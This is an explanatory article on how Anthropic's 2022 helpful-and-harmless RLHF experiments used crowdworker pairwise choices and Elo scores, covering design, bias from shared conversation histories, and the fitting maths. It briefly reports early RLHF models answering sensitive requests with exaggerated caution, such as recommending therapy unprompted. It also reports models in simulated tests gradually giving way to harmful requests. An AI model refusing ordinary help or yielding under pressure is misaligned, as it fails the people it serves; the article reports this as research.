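# Crowdworker Elo ratings in Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless assistant experiments

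## What the 2022 experiments measured and why they used Elo scores

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, trained further to answer requests in conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained such assistants. It reports much of the progress as Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess federations give to players. Anthropic hired workers through two online labour markets, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, to chat with two models at the same time. At each turn, both models responded and the worker chose one response. The scores condense many of these choices into a single number for each model.

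The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They wanted to test training techniques and avoided prescribing how an assistant should behave. A helpfulness score therefore measures what these workers preferred when Anthropic asked them to pick the more helpful and honest response.

### How Anthropic trained the assistants

Anthropic started from ordinary language models of seven sizes, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion (52B) parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each size was roughly four times the one below it.

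A plain language model continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed habit of acting as an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found a simple way to make it act as one. They put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message, and the model continued in the manner of the polite and accurate assistant in those examples. But a prompt that long takes up room in the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and it requires extra computation every time. Context distillation removes the need for the prompt. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the 52B model assigned to each next word with the prompt in place, then trained a model to assign the same probabilities without it. The assistants that Anthropic later trained with human feedback started from these context-distilled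 models, and the 52B version is the reference point for the Elo scores. None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, but Askell and colleagues observed that models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

Anthropic then collected comparisons, in each of which a worker chose between two responses at one step of a conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness sessions, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness sessions, they red-teamed the model, which means they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response.

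Anthropic trained preference models (PMs) on these comparisons. A PM is a language model that scores the last response in a conversation. The difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a worker would choose.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preference model (PM) to score responses automatically. Anthropic started with a context-distilled language model. For each prompt, the language model wrote a response, the PM scored it, and the training program adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Of the roughly half a million prompts, 137,000 came from the conversations with workers, and a language model generated the other 369,000 in imitation of good human queries.

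The workers' comparisons determine which responses the preference model (PM) rewards, and further comparisons determine the Elo scores of the resulting models. Anthropic also added the comparisons from its model tests to the training data. An Elo score still provides information that a PM score doesn't, because it is based on people reading the new model's responses and choosing between them.

Anthropic trained the helpful-only RLHF models on helpfulness data alone and the HH models on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models also differ in how recent their data are. Anthropic gathered its main data in three rounds, showing workers better models each time. In the middle round it used rejection sampling, in which the context-distilled model wrote several responses, most often sixteen, and the worker saw only the one with the highest preference model (PM) score.

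| Round | Models that workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52B context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a PM picking the response | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF models | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic trained static models on the base and rejection-sampling data, and online models on all the data, including that from the online round. During that round of about five weeks, it trained new PMs and RLHF models roughly once a week and deployed them to the workers. Bai and colleagues reasoned that PMs become unreliable at comparing very good responses because their training data contain few of them, and that better models would supply more. The online round included no red-teaming, so the online HH models' harmlessness data came only from older models' responses.

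### Why the workers compared and did not grade

Most of what people ask of an assistant has no single right answer that a program can check, as a sum does. For example, the Anthropic researchers asked one of their models to write to a job candidate and offer her a different role from the one she had interviewed for. A good email could be long or short, warm or brisk, and no answer key could list every good version. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes open-ended tasks as ones without a unique reference answer, where evaluation has to rely on preferences, rubrics or live comparison.

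Bai and colleagues thought human feedback was most valuable when people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They chose conversation for that reason, and because almost any task involving text can be done through it.

Crowdworkers can give each response an absolute rating, say from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two responses. Google's LaMDA project, which trained a dialogue model at about the same time, collected absolute ratings. These are known to be inconsistent, because workers apply different standards and the same worker may grow stricter or more generous over an afternoon. Choosing between two responses on the same screen avoids this problem, since a harsh judge and a lenient judge can both pick the better one.

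Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods on Mechanical Turk, the platform that later supplied most of Anthropic's data. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each. In each experiment, some people, chosen at random, gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and the rest saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings so they could count errors the same way for both groups. On city distances, people who gave numbers put 46% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 17% for people who compared directly. The median time for the task was 305 seconds for those who gave numbers and 84 seconds for those who compared.

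The advantage was smaller in the two tasks that most resemble judging an assistant, which were rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of image-search results. Neither task had true answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often participants disagreed with one another. Comparing instead of grading reduced disagreement only from 31% to 29% for taglines and from 27% to 22% for search results, though it was still clearly faster in both. A comparison also carries less information than a grade, because it shows which response won but not by how much. Shah and colleagues therefore recommended comparisons only where they are not too noisy, and suggested running a small trial to check. For open-ended help, their results support comparison mainly because it is faster and cheaper, and only weakly because it is more accurate. Some researchers now collect both. *Artificial Hivemind*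 (2025), a study of open-ended questions that may have several equally valid responses, collected 18,750 human grades on a five-point scale as well as choices between pairs.

### From chess ratings to language models

The win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which workers chose a given model's response, is enough to compare two models. For a dozen models, the win rates form a large table, and workers may have compared some pairs often and others never. Elo ratings turn that table into a single ranked list.

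Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the Elo rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Only the difference between two ratings predicts a result. Players with equal ratings are each expected to score half the available points. If one player is rated 100 points higher, that player is expected to score 64%, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, so Anthropic needed a reference model to measure ratings against.

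Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the same idea in statistics back to Ernst Zermelo, who worked out the method for chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is now named after them. Their model gives every item a positive strength. The probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Elo ratings are closely related, but they express strength on a scale where the win probability depends on the difference between two ratings instead of their ratio.

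Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If workers choose model A over model B at two to one, and B over C at three to one, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose A over C at six to one, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. In Elo points, these leads are about 120 and 191, which add up to 311. People's choices can violate this assumption. If workers favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, no list of scores could represent their choices. Hamilton and colleagues note that the main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, links scores to probabilities with a different curve but usually gives very similar results, so Anthropic's choice of curve matters little.

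Chess federations update ratings as new results come in, because players improve and decline. Anthropic's researchers compared fixed copies of models, so they could fit all the scores together to the whole record of wins. They had developed this procedure for the work by Askell and colleagues published in December 2021. Anthropic had not yet trained assistants with RLHF then, and the researchers wanted to know how much the long prompt helped and whether larger models made better assistants.

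For each conversation, the researchers picked a pair of models, and each model wrote one response to every message from the worker. They collected about 6,000 comparisons. Most of the test compared models of five sizes, from about 200 million to 52 billion parameters, all with the full prompt of fourteen conversations. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the researchers also tested a model prompted with just one conversation and a context-distilled model, each against the fully prompted model of the same size. The short prompt seemed to do worse. Workers preferred the full prompt to context distillation about 53% of the time, which the researchers regarded as weak evidence that distillation slightly reduces quality.

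The effect of model size was more puzzling. In this first use of the method at Anthropic, Elo scores rose by about the same amount each time model size was multiplied by the same factor, up to 13B parameters, but hardly changed between 13B and 52B. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They suspected that the workers, who had received only simple instructions and had a reason to finish quickly, might have missed what the larger model did better.

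### The chart and the claim

The 2022 paper opens with a chart of Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness against model size. It covers the context-distilled, static RLHF and online RLHF models, with helpful-only and HH versions. The chart also shows each score as a win rate against the 52B context-distilled model. A model with the same score as that one wins half of their comparisons, and a model 100 points above it wins 64%. Workers in the harmlessness tests picked the worse response, but the researchers oriented the scores so that higher is better for both qualities.

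A horizontal band marks the level of human writers. Anthropic hired professionals to write exemplary conversations between a person and an assistant, removed the final response from each, and had its best online models respond to the same prompts. To avoid showing only lucky results, the researchers generated 17 responses from each model and used the one with the median PM score. Workers preferred the HH model's responses to the writers' 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's 51% of the time. The helpful-only model did better than the HH model in the other tests of helpfulness, so the researchers drew a wide band instead of a line to reflect the conflict. They also cautioned that many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions".

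In the chart, the RLHF models score well above the context-distilled ones, and the two groups form roughly parallel lines. Online models score higher than static ones. The helpful-only models are far easier to provoke into harmful responses, while the HH models combine high helpfulness with much less harm. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF improves both helpfulness and harmlessness "by a huge margin" compared with simply making models larger. This claim compares the gap between the lines with the rise along the context-distilled line. The doubt from 2021 applies here, because if workers overlook some of what a larger model does better, that rise looks smaller than it should and the gain from RLHF looks larger by comparison.

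The researchers also worried that using "essentially the chess rating system" to rank assistants, with human writers on the same chart, could trivialise language, which is a medium of culture and more than a game. The comparison with chess also has a practical weakness, because a win in these tests depends on a worker's opinion rather than on the rules of a game.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between responses from two unnamed models, has since made blind comparison with Elo-style scoring what *LitReview Arena* (2026) calls the "now-standard recipe". Criticism of the approach has also grown. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), such rankings tend to reward responses that seem helpful and only weakly reward factual correctness, honesty and safety. Responses can also gain votes for being longer, and the order in which they appear can affect the result.

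Anthropic's charts show that workers came to choose the newer models more often. A 100-point gap between two of those models may reflect a difference between the assistants, but it may also depend partly on the workers, their conversations and how the scores were calculated.

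## Running the comparison when the worker steers the conversation

In the tests by Bai and colleagues, each time a worker chose between the two models' responses, only the chosen one joined the conversation. The worker then wrote a follow-up, and both models responded to the conversation so far, regardless of which model had written the earlier responses.

Let *h*₁ be the worker's opening message. At step *t*, models A and B each respond to the same history *h*ₜ, producing *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ, and the worker chooses one of the two as *c*ₜ. The next history, *h*ₜ₊₁, consists of *h*ₜ, then *c*ₜ, then the worker's next message, so each step depends on the earlier choices. The researchers left out choices the worker was unsure about, counted each remaining choice as a win for the chosen model, pooled the wins across steps and conversations, and fitted Elo scores to the totals.

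If the test conversations had about four comparisons each, like those in the training data, roughly a quarter of the choices came from the first step. At every later step, both models were responding to a conversation that already included a response from one of them.

The tests overlapped with ordinary data collection and used the same interface, but a test needed responses from two different models, while in data collection both could come from the same one. During the online round, the researchers often deployed several RLHF models at once, partly to learn from routine conversations which model workers preferred. In that round they also let the Upwork workers rewrite a response. When a worker did so, the researchers stored a comparison between the rewrite and the original instead of the choice between two models. They estimated that this affected less than 10% of the online data.

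For the helpfulness task, the longer instructions told workers to ask whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. Drawing out information that would make it easier to help later in the conversation could also count as an attempt. A worker who read the instructions this way could therefore choose a clarifying question over the other response at that step.

### Sampling and waiting

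A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. With top-p sampling, the program draws only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. This keeps most strange words out of the text.

Bai and colleagues turned off top-p sampling for every model when they compared snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They chose this setting to suit the RLHF models, which gave better responses without top-p sampling, presumably because RLHF training had also run without it. Reinforcement learning typically narrows the range of a model's responses, so an RLHF model will seldom produce a strange word even with top-p sampling off. A context-distilled model has a wider range, so the setting probably harms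 its responses more. Some of the RLHF models' lead may therefore come from the sampling setting.

The setting may also have changed how much model size seemed to matter. The context-distilled models' Elo scores varied less with size than those of the prompted models in the 2021 test by Askell and colleagues. Bai and colleagues named the missing filter as the main difference between the two tests. They thought that changes in the workforce might also have contributed, along with the workers' expectations, which had risen after weeks of talking mostly to RLHF models. Whatever the cause, the smaller gain from size again makes RLHF look better by comparison.

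An ordinary model's response can appear word by word as the model produces it, but a model with rejection sampling has to finish all its candidate responses before the preference model (PM) can pick one. A worker who could read one response while waiting for the other might choose based on speed, or settle on the first before the second arrived. The researchers therefore showed neither response until both were complete.

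Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) kept this difference in speed in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They had 23,404 people compare pairs of models from a pool of 28, and both responses appeared word by word, so participants could see which model was faster. Speed matters to someone using an assistant, and a score that includes it measures something broader than Anthropic's did.

### The worker picks the topic

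Anthropic's workers chose the topics, so a helpfulness score averages over the requests they thought of during the weeks of the test. Both models always received the same request, so neither could get an easier one by luck. But the choice of topics affects how far apart two models appear. If they differ mainly in how well they explain computer code and nobody asks about code, their scores will be close.

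The mix of topics probably changed during the project. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and they suspected that workers who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. They also noticed that choosing between responses got harder as conversations became more sophisticated. Harder choices tend to push win rates towards 50%, so the same two models could have shown a smaller gap late in the project than at the start.

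Petrova and colleagues let participants choose what to talk about. A language model later classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. At the end, each participant compared the models on five qualities. They declared a tie 10% of the time on which model was better overall and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been about equally safe, but the researchers also thought that open-ended conversations might not bring out the behaviour people need to see to judge safety. If so, Anthropic had good reason to run separate sessions in which workers tried to provoke harm, because a free choice of topic would have left most pairs of models looking equally safe.

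Paid workers also have to invent something to ask for. The data company Scale runs a leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, that collects votes from people who are already using a chat tool. It occasionally shows them two responses side by side, and they can vote, skip or opt out. These requests are more realistic, but they come only from people who use the tool and choose to vote, so they are also a selected sample.

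### Two models share one history

*Beyond Single-Turn*, a 2025 survey, classifies an evaluation as static if the conversation history is fixed in advance and interactive if the model's response changes what it receives next. Anthropic's design is interactive for the model that won the previous step but closer to static for the losing model, which has to continue from a response it didn't write.

As an invented example, suppose workers choose model A 75% of the time at the first step of a conversation and 62% of the time at each of three later steps, with each choice independent of the others. By the fourth step, the history contains three earlier responses. Model A wrote all three in about 29% of conversations (0.75 × 0.62 × 0.62), and model B wrote all three in fewer than 4% (0.25 × 0.38 × 0.38). The other two-thirds have responses from both models. The test therefore almost never shows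 how model B would handle a whole conversation of its own, and usually doesn't show it for model A either.

Experiments with simulated users suggest that a model's final response can depend heavily on whether it or another model wrote the earlier replies. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user whose requirements change during a conversation, and an automated check decided whether the tested model's final response met them. The researchers then took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When they gave the failing model the passing model's conversation and had it write only the final response, it passed 62.5% of the time. The passing model failed 60.4% of the time when given the failing model's conversation. As a control, they gave models a conversation from their own earlier run, and none of the results changed.

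The user's messages accounted for much of this effect. Chen and colleagues also replayed only the simulated user's messages from the other model's conversation and let the tested model write its own responses. The tested model's result still changed to match the other model's in 45.8% of the cases that had started as failures and 54.2% of those that had started as passes, compared with 3.6% in the control. A user's follow-ups fit the response that prompted them, and in Anthropic's tests, too, the worker wrote each follow-up in reply to the response that had just won.

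*TurnFlow* is a stress test in which small early commitments can ruin the final response, so the effect would probably be weaker in ordinary requests for help. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in role-play, where a model stays in character over a long conversation. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, they took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, left the user's messages unchanged, and rewrote the character's side to make it better or worse. Four models then continued each version, and a language model scored the results on a five-point scale. Compared with the original history, the better one raised the average score by about 0.21, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13.

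Anthropic's shared history avoids part of this problem. Both models see the same history at each step, so if a good history improves both responses equally, the worker's choice between them doesn't change. But a shared history should still narrow the gap between two models after the first step. A weaker model that continues from a strong response can copy its format and tone and build on its facts, and a stronger model may have to repair a mistake it didn't make. This narrowing is an inference from experiments with simulated users and automated scoring, and Anthropic's human workers may have behaved differently.

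The shared history also lets one model benefit from the other's earlier responses. Suppose model A asks a good clarifying question at step two, and the worker's reply makes the task much clearer. Both models benefit equally from that reply at step three. If model B then writes the better draft, it wins, even though it might never have asked the question. The scores therefore mostly measure the quality of the next response, and only slightly how well a model guides a conversation. RLHF training in these experiments had the same limit, because the researchers trained each model to write one response to an existing conversation and left training over several steps for later work.

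The conversation histories in the tests also differed from those in RLHF training, where other models had written the earlier responses. Bai and colleagues found that this distribution shift explained much of the error in the preference model's predictions of Elo scores.

### How the later steps change the score

In the invented example, pooling the steps also hides how much more clearly workers preferred Model A at the start. Model A wins 75% of first steps, a lead of 191 Elo points, and 62% of later steps, a lead of 85 points. With one first step and three later ones, the pooled win rate is (75 + 62 + 62 + 62) ÷ 4, or 65.25%, which gives a lead of about 109 points.

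The pooled score also depends on how long the workers keep talking. The table uses the same invented win rates and changes only the length of the conversation.

| Steps in each conversation | Pooled win rate for model A | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 2 | 68.5% | 135 |
| 4 | 65.25% | 109 |
| 8 | 63.6% | 97 |

Both models are the same in every row. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers per task, which encouraged quicker conversations, and paid its Upwork workers by the hour. A change in the mix of workers could therefore have moved the scores slightly, if win rates differed between early and late steps.

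Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested the same design in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, a few months before Anthropic published its results. Workers chatted with two bots at once, chose a response at every turn, and continued from the one they had chosen. The strongest bot, a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, won about half of the first one or two turns against most of the others and did better later on. Every conversation opened with "Hi!", and two greetings give a worker little basis for a choice. The researchers also considered that workers might judge later responses partly on their impressions of earlier ones.

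In one of their comparisons, the opening greeting changed which bot came out ahead. Workers preferred the large BlenderBot to one with 90 million parameters in 48% of all turns, but in 52% when the researchers left out the first turn. The smaller bot probably won the first turn because it started with "Hi" or "Hello" much more often. With a few hundred choices, leads this small could be chance, but they show that a single turn of little interest can reverse a close result.

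Anthropic's workers usually opened with a request, so the first step of their conversations was a real comparison. Bai and colleagues found that preference models predicted workers' choices somewhat better at the first step than at later steps, where their accuracy was nearly constant. This may be because the first choice was clearer, or only because short histories are easier for a preference model to process.

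Researchers can also count whole conversations instead of steps. Smith and colleagues compared the large BlenderBot with a model of the same size that had no training on dialogue. Workers preferred BlenderBot in 82% of turns, excluding the opening turn. When the researchers counted each conversation as a win for the bot preferred in more of its turns, BlenderBot won 93% of conversations. On an Elo scale, the same choices would give BlenderBot a lead of about 263 points by turns and 449 by conversations. Anthropic counted steps, so its scores predict which response a worker will choose next, but not which model would win most of the turns in a conversation.

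### Red-teaming and the direction of the choice

In the red-teaming sessions, the conversation continued from the more harmful response. If one model refused to help plan a robbery and the other offered a suggestion, the suggestion became part of the history and the worker could build on it. The red-teaming conversations therefore tended to become more harmful as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations tended to improve.

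Bai and colleagues chose this direction so that workers could fully exploit the models' weaknesses, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour, but they later considered it a poor way to collect training data. They wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps persuade the person to drop it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their data contained almost no guidance on how to do this after the first step, because the worker had moved the conversation away from the better response each time. A model could learn from the comparisons what to avoid, but not how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Many RLHF models from earlier in the project answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger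 share of helpfulness prompts.

Bai and colleagues considered reversing the choice, so that workers would provoke the models but continue from the best response. In early versions of the experiment, picking the least harmful response while trying to produce harmful behaviour occasionally confused workers, and this often led to errors in the data. The researchers concluded that they would need clearer instructions. They gave no error rate, but even occasional mistakes can shrink a model's Elo lead. If workers clicked the wrong response a hypothetical one time in ten, a model that should win 75% of comparisons would win 70%, and its lead would fall from 191 Elo points to 147.

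Whether workers picked the better or the worse response is well documented for the training data but less so for the harmlessness tests. Bai and colleagues state that the harmlessness scores come from workers' preferences and that a higher score is better. They write that workers in the tests choose the response "they prefer", and they give no separate rule for harmlessness. But in the only red-teaming interface they describe, workers choose the more harmful response. Most likely, workers in the harmlessness tests also picked the more harmful response, and the researchers counted each pick against the model that wrote it.

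If that reading is right, the shared history affects what the harmlessness scores measure. In a test between a helpful-only model and an HH model, the helpful-only model will usually write the more harmful response, so the conversation will usually continue from its words. By the third step, the HH model has to respond as if it had already agreed to help twice. It might recover and refuse, or it might keep helping. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated conversations, where models recognised a limit at first and then gradually gave way as the user asked for more. A harmlessness score from such a test therefore partly measures how well a model recovers after a conversation has gone wrong. Only the first step directly tests how often the HH model would have let things go wrong by itself.

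### Other ways to run the conversation

Researchers who compare assistants have several alternatives to a shared history. They differ mainly in where the earlier responses come from.

| Design | Source of the assistant's earlier responses | What a win means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | There are none | A better opening response |
| Fixed histories | Another model or a person, in advance | A better continuation of someone else's conversation |
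| Shared history | Either tested model, as the worker chose | A better next response, averaged over steps |
| Same messages, separate histories | Each model itself | Better handling of one set of user messages |
| Separate conversations | Each model itself | A better conversation as a whole |

Fixed prompts are the cheapest option and the easiest to repeat, because researchers can give the same requests to every model, including later ones. But a good opening response doesn't guarantee a good conversation. In *TurnWise* (2026), researchers compared a model's responses at the end of a conversation with the same model's responses to an equivalent single message. A win rate below 50% for the conversational version means the conversation itself made the responses worse. The researchers concluded that conversational ability should be measured separately.

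Fixed prompts can also exaggerate the difference that a person would notice. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 25 percentage points in accuracy when they answered questions alone. When people answered the questions with the models' help, the gap fell to 5 points in one version of the experiment. A person can notice an error, ask again or supply missing knowledge, which probably helps the weaker model more. Anthropic's workers could do the same, so its Elo scores partly reflect their help, although both models in a test shared the benefit.

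Fixed histories let researchers test later steps under identical conditions. Anthropic used them for its comparison with professional writers. According to *One Battle After Another* (2025), such tests give controlled and consistent comparisons but miss how a model's earlier responses shape the conversation. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tests measure a model's quality given a particular history, and that the result may not hold for a history the model would have produced itself. The shared history in Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons has the same weakness at later steps, but it comes from the two models being tested and a person reacting to them.

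Separate conversations are the most direct way to learn what a model is like to talk to. In *HAL* (2026), a project that trained models to sound more human, participants had to exchange at least two turns with each of two chatbots before judging which was more human-like. Each chatbot could then be repetitive, forgetful or charming without affecting the conversation with the other. But researchers have less control over separate conversations, and Petrova and colleagues rejected them because they can diverge until a fair comparison is impossible. If one model gives a brief fact and the other gives a long tutorial, the person will ask them different follow-up questions, and the verdict will depend partly on which questions were harder.

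Petrova and colleagues compromised by sending every participant message to both models and asking for verdicts only at the end. This design has its own problem, because a follow-up may suit only one of the two responses. If one response asks how many guests are coming and the other is a finished menu, "twelve" makes sense only as a reply to the first. The design also yields fewer choices. Participants exchanged a median of six turns and took about 15 minutes to reach one overall verdict, whereas six turns in Anthropic's design would give up to six choices.

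The best design depends partly on how the models differ. Smith and colleagues also had workers read pairs of complete conversations and say which bot they would prefer to talk to. The bot with dialogue training beat the one without it 93% of the time when workers chose at every turn, but only 70% of the time when they judged whole conversations. The researchers suspected that nonsense is more obvious to a person in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. For the large and small BlenderBots, which differed more subtly, judging whole conversations worked slightly better. The larger bot won 56% of the time by that method and 49% when workers chose at every turn. The study compared only three pairs of chatbots, too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, Anthropic's method was well suited to comparing RLHF models with context-distilled ones, where the differences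 were large, and less suited to comparing neighbouring snapshots from the same training run.

A small change to Anthropic's method would show how much the shared history affects win rates. Workers would still choose the better response, but a coin flip would decide which response the conversation continued from. The researchers could then compare model A's win rate after its own responses with its win rate after model B's. Without the coin flip, this comparison would be misleading, because conversations in which A has just won are often about topics on which A is stronger. About half the time, however, workers would have to continue from the response they had just rejected, which would make the conversations less natural and might annoy the workers.

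## Turning win counts into Elo scores

Crowdworkers' comparisons of two models gave Anthropic's researchers a win count for each model. A one-line formula converts the two counts into a lead in Elo points. Fitting a single score to each of a dozen models is harder, because the results from different pairs are never perfectly consistent.

### The likelihood of a record of wins

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues give the equation behind their scores, numbered B.1:

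log P(N_A, N_B | E_A, E_B) = −N_A log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B log(1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

N_A and N_B are the numbers of wins for models A and B, and E_A and E_B are their Elo scores. P is the probability of that record of wins given those scores. r_A and r_B are the Elo scores converted to larger units by r = E × (log 10)/400, or about E/174. Here "log" means the natural logarithm, whose base, e, is about 2.718.

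The equation follows from assuming that A wins any single comparison with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

and that B wins otherwise. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is p multiplied by itself N_A times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself N_B times. With thousands of comparisons this product is extremely small, so statisticians take its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition. Each win for A adds log p, which is the same as −log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), and each win for B adds the matching term with A and B swapped.

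The researchers knew the win counts and wanted the scores, so they used the equation in reverse and looked for the scores that would have made those counts most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose workers chose model A in 640 of 1,000 comparisons. The table lists five possible Elo leads for A.

| Lead for A, in Elo points | Predicted win rate | Log-likelihood of 640 wins in 1,000 |
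|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | −693.1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | −663.2 |
| 100 | 64.0% | −653.4 |
| 150 | 70.3% | −662.7 |
| 200 | 76.0% | −689.2 |

The best estimate of the Elo lead is the one with the log-likelihood closest to zero. With only two models, this is always the lead at which the predicted win rate equals the observed one. It equals 400 times the base-10 logarithm of N_A/N_B, where N_A and N_B are the models' win counts. For 640 wins and 360 losses, the ratio is 1.78 and the lead is about 100 points. For 760 wins and 240 losses, the ratio is 3.17 and the lead is about 200 points. A record of 64 wins in 100 would also give about 100 points, but with much more uncertainty.

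### The win-rate formula and the number 174

In Elo points, the probability that A wins becomes

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is A's score minus B's. This is the same formula as before, because e raised to the power log 10 is 10. For the ten-to-one lead of 400 points, it gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%.

In the main text of their paper, Bai and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, as equation 2.1. If Δ is the model's own lead, which is the natural reading, the printed version gives a model that is 100 points ahead a win rate of 36%. The formula is correct only if Δ is the opponent's score minus the model's. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity by writing out both ratings, with the opponent's first. The likelihood in Anthropic's appendix has the correct order, so the error is probably only in the notation and gives no reason to doubt the published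 scores. Below, a lead is a model's own score minus its opponent's, so a positive lead means a win rate above 50%.

Equation 2.1 also states that one unit of preference model (PM) score is worth about 174 Elo points. A PM is trained so that a response scoring s higher than another wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the two formulas to predict the same win rate, e^s must equal 10^(Δ/400). Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives s = Δ × (log 10)/400, and therefore

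Δ = s × 400/(log 10) = s × 400/2.3026 ≈ 173.7 × s

A response that a preference model (PM) scores one unit higher than another should win 73% of the time, the same rate expected of a model with a 174-point Elo lead. Converting PM scores to Elo changes the units but doesn't make the PM's predictions more accurate.

PM training and Elo fitting also use the same mathematics. For each comparison, PM training minimizes log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)), which is one term of equation B.1 with its sign reversed. Askell and colleagues used the same function to fit their 2021 Elo scores. But a PM has to score any response it receives, while the Elo fit needs only one number for each model. Bai and colleagues considered the two scales conceptually interchangeable but kept both to avoid confusion, using Elo for the workers' choices and PM scores for training.

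### Fitting several models at once

For more than two models, the researchers sum equation B.1 over every pair that workers compared and look for the scores that maximize the total. A pair with 500 comparisons has more influence on the scores than a pair with 50 because it contributes more terms.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) derives that, under the best scores, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. This condition makes it possible to check a small example by hand. Suppose workers compared models A and B 100 times, B and C 100 times, and A and C only 20 times.

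| Pair | Wins for the first model | Lead from this pair alone | Lead in the joint fit | Wins that the joint fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64 of 100 | 100 | 93 | 63.1 |
| B and C | 64 of 100 | 100 | 93 | 63.1 |
| A and C | 14 of 20 | 147 | 186 | 14.9 |

Model A won 64 + 14 = 78 comparisons, and the fit predicts 63.1 + 14.9 = 78. The totals for B and C match too.

The 20 direct comparisons give A a 147-point lead over C. Adding A's 100-point lead over B to B's 100-point lead over C gives an indirect estimate of 200. The joint fit gives 186, which is closer to the indirect estimate because that estimate is based on 200 comparisons. Including the direct comparisons also lowers the other two leads from 100 to 93. Every comparison in a connected group of models can therefore affect every score, including the scores of models that were not part of that comparison.

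A computer finds these numbers by repeated correction. Zermelo's method, devised for chess, starts each model with a strength of 1. Each round divides a model's total wins by a sum over its opponents to get its new strength. Each opponent's term in the sum is the number of comparisons between the two models divided by the sum of their current strengths. A's strength after the first round is 78 ÷ (100/2 + 20/2), or 1.3. B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.7, which puts A 108 points ahead of C. The gap grows to 151 points after a second round and approaches 186 with further rounds. Newman rearranged the formula to reach the same answer over a hundred times faster in some cases, though the speed hardly matters for a dozen models.

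The 2021 test by Askell and colleagues gives a real example with three models, which had 800 million, 3 billion and 13 billion parameters. Workers preferred the 3-billion model to the smallest 60% of the time, and the 13-billion model to the 3-billion one 66% of the time. Those rates are odds of 1.5 and 1.94, which multiply to 2.91, so the largest model should beat the smallest 74.4% of the time. When workers compared those two directly, they preferred the largest 74% of the time. The published table gives the rates but not the number of comparisons behind each, so a reader can check this agreement but can't repeat the exact fit.

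Some win records don't give every model a finite score. If a model won all 20 of its comparisons, a higher score would always make that record more probable, so its estimate would grow without limit. If it had instead lost one of the 20, all against the same opponent, its estimate would be about 512 points above that opponent's. More generally, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that a unique and finite solution exists only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming in advance that extreme scores are unlikely, which pulls the estimates towards the middle.

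### Chess ratings depend on the order of games

After each game, a chess federation changes a player's rating by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. K sets the size of the adjustment. Boubdir and colleagues give 16 as the usual value for experienced players and 32 for novices.

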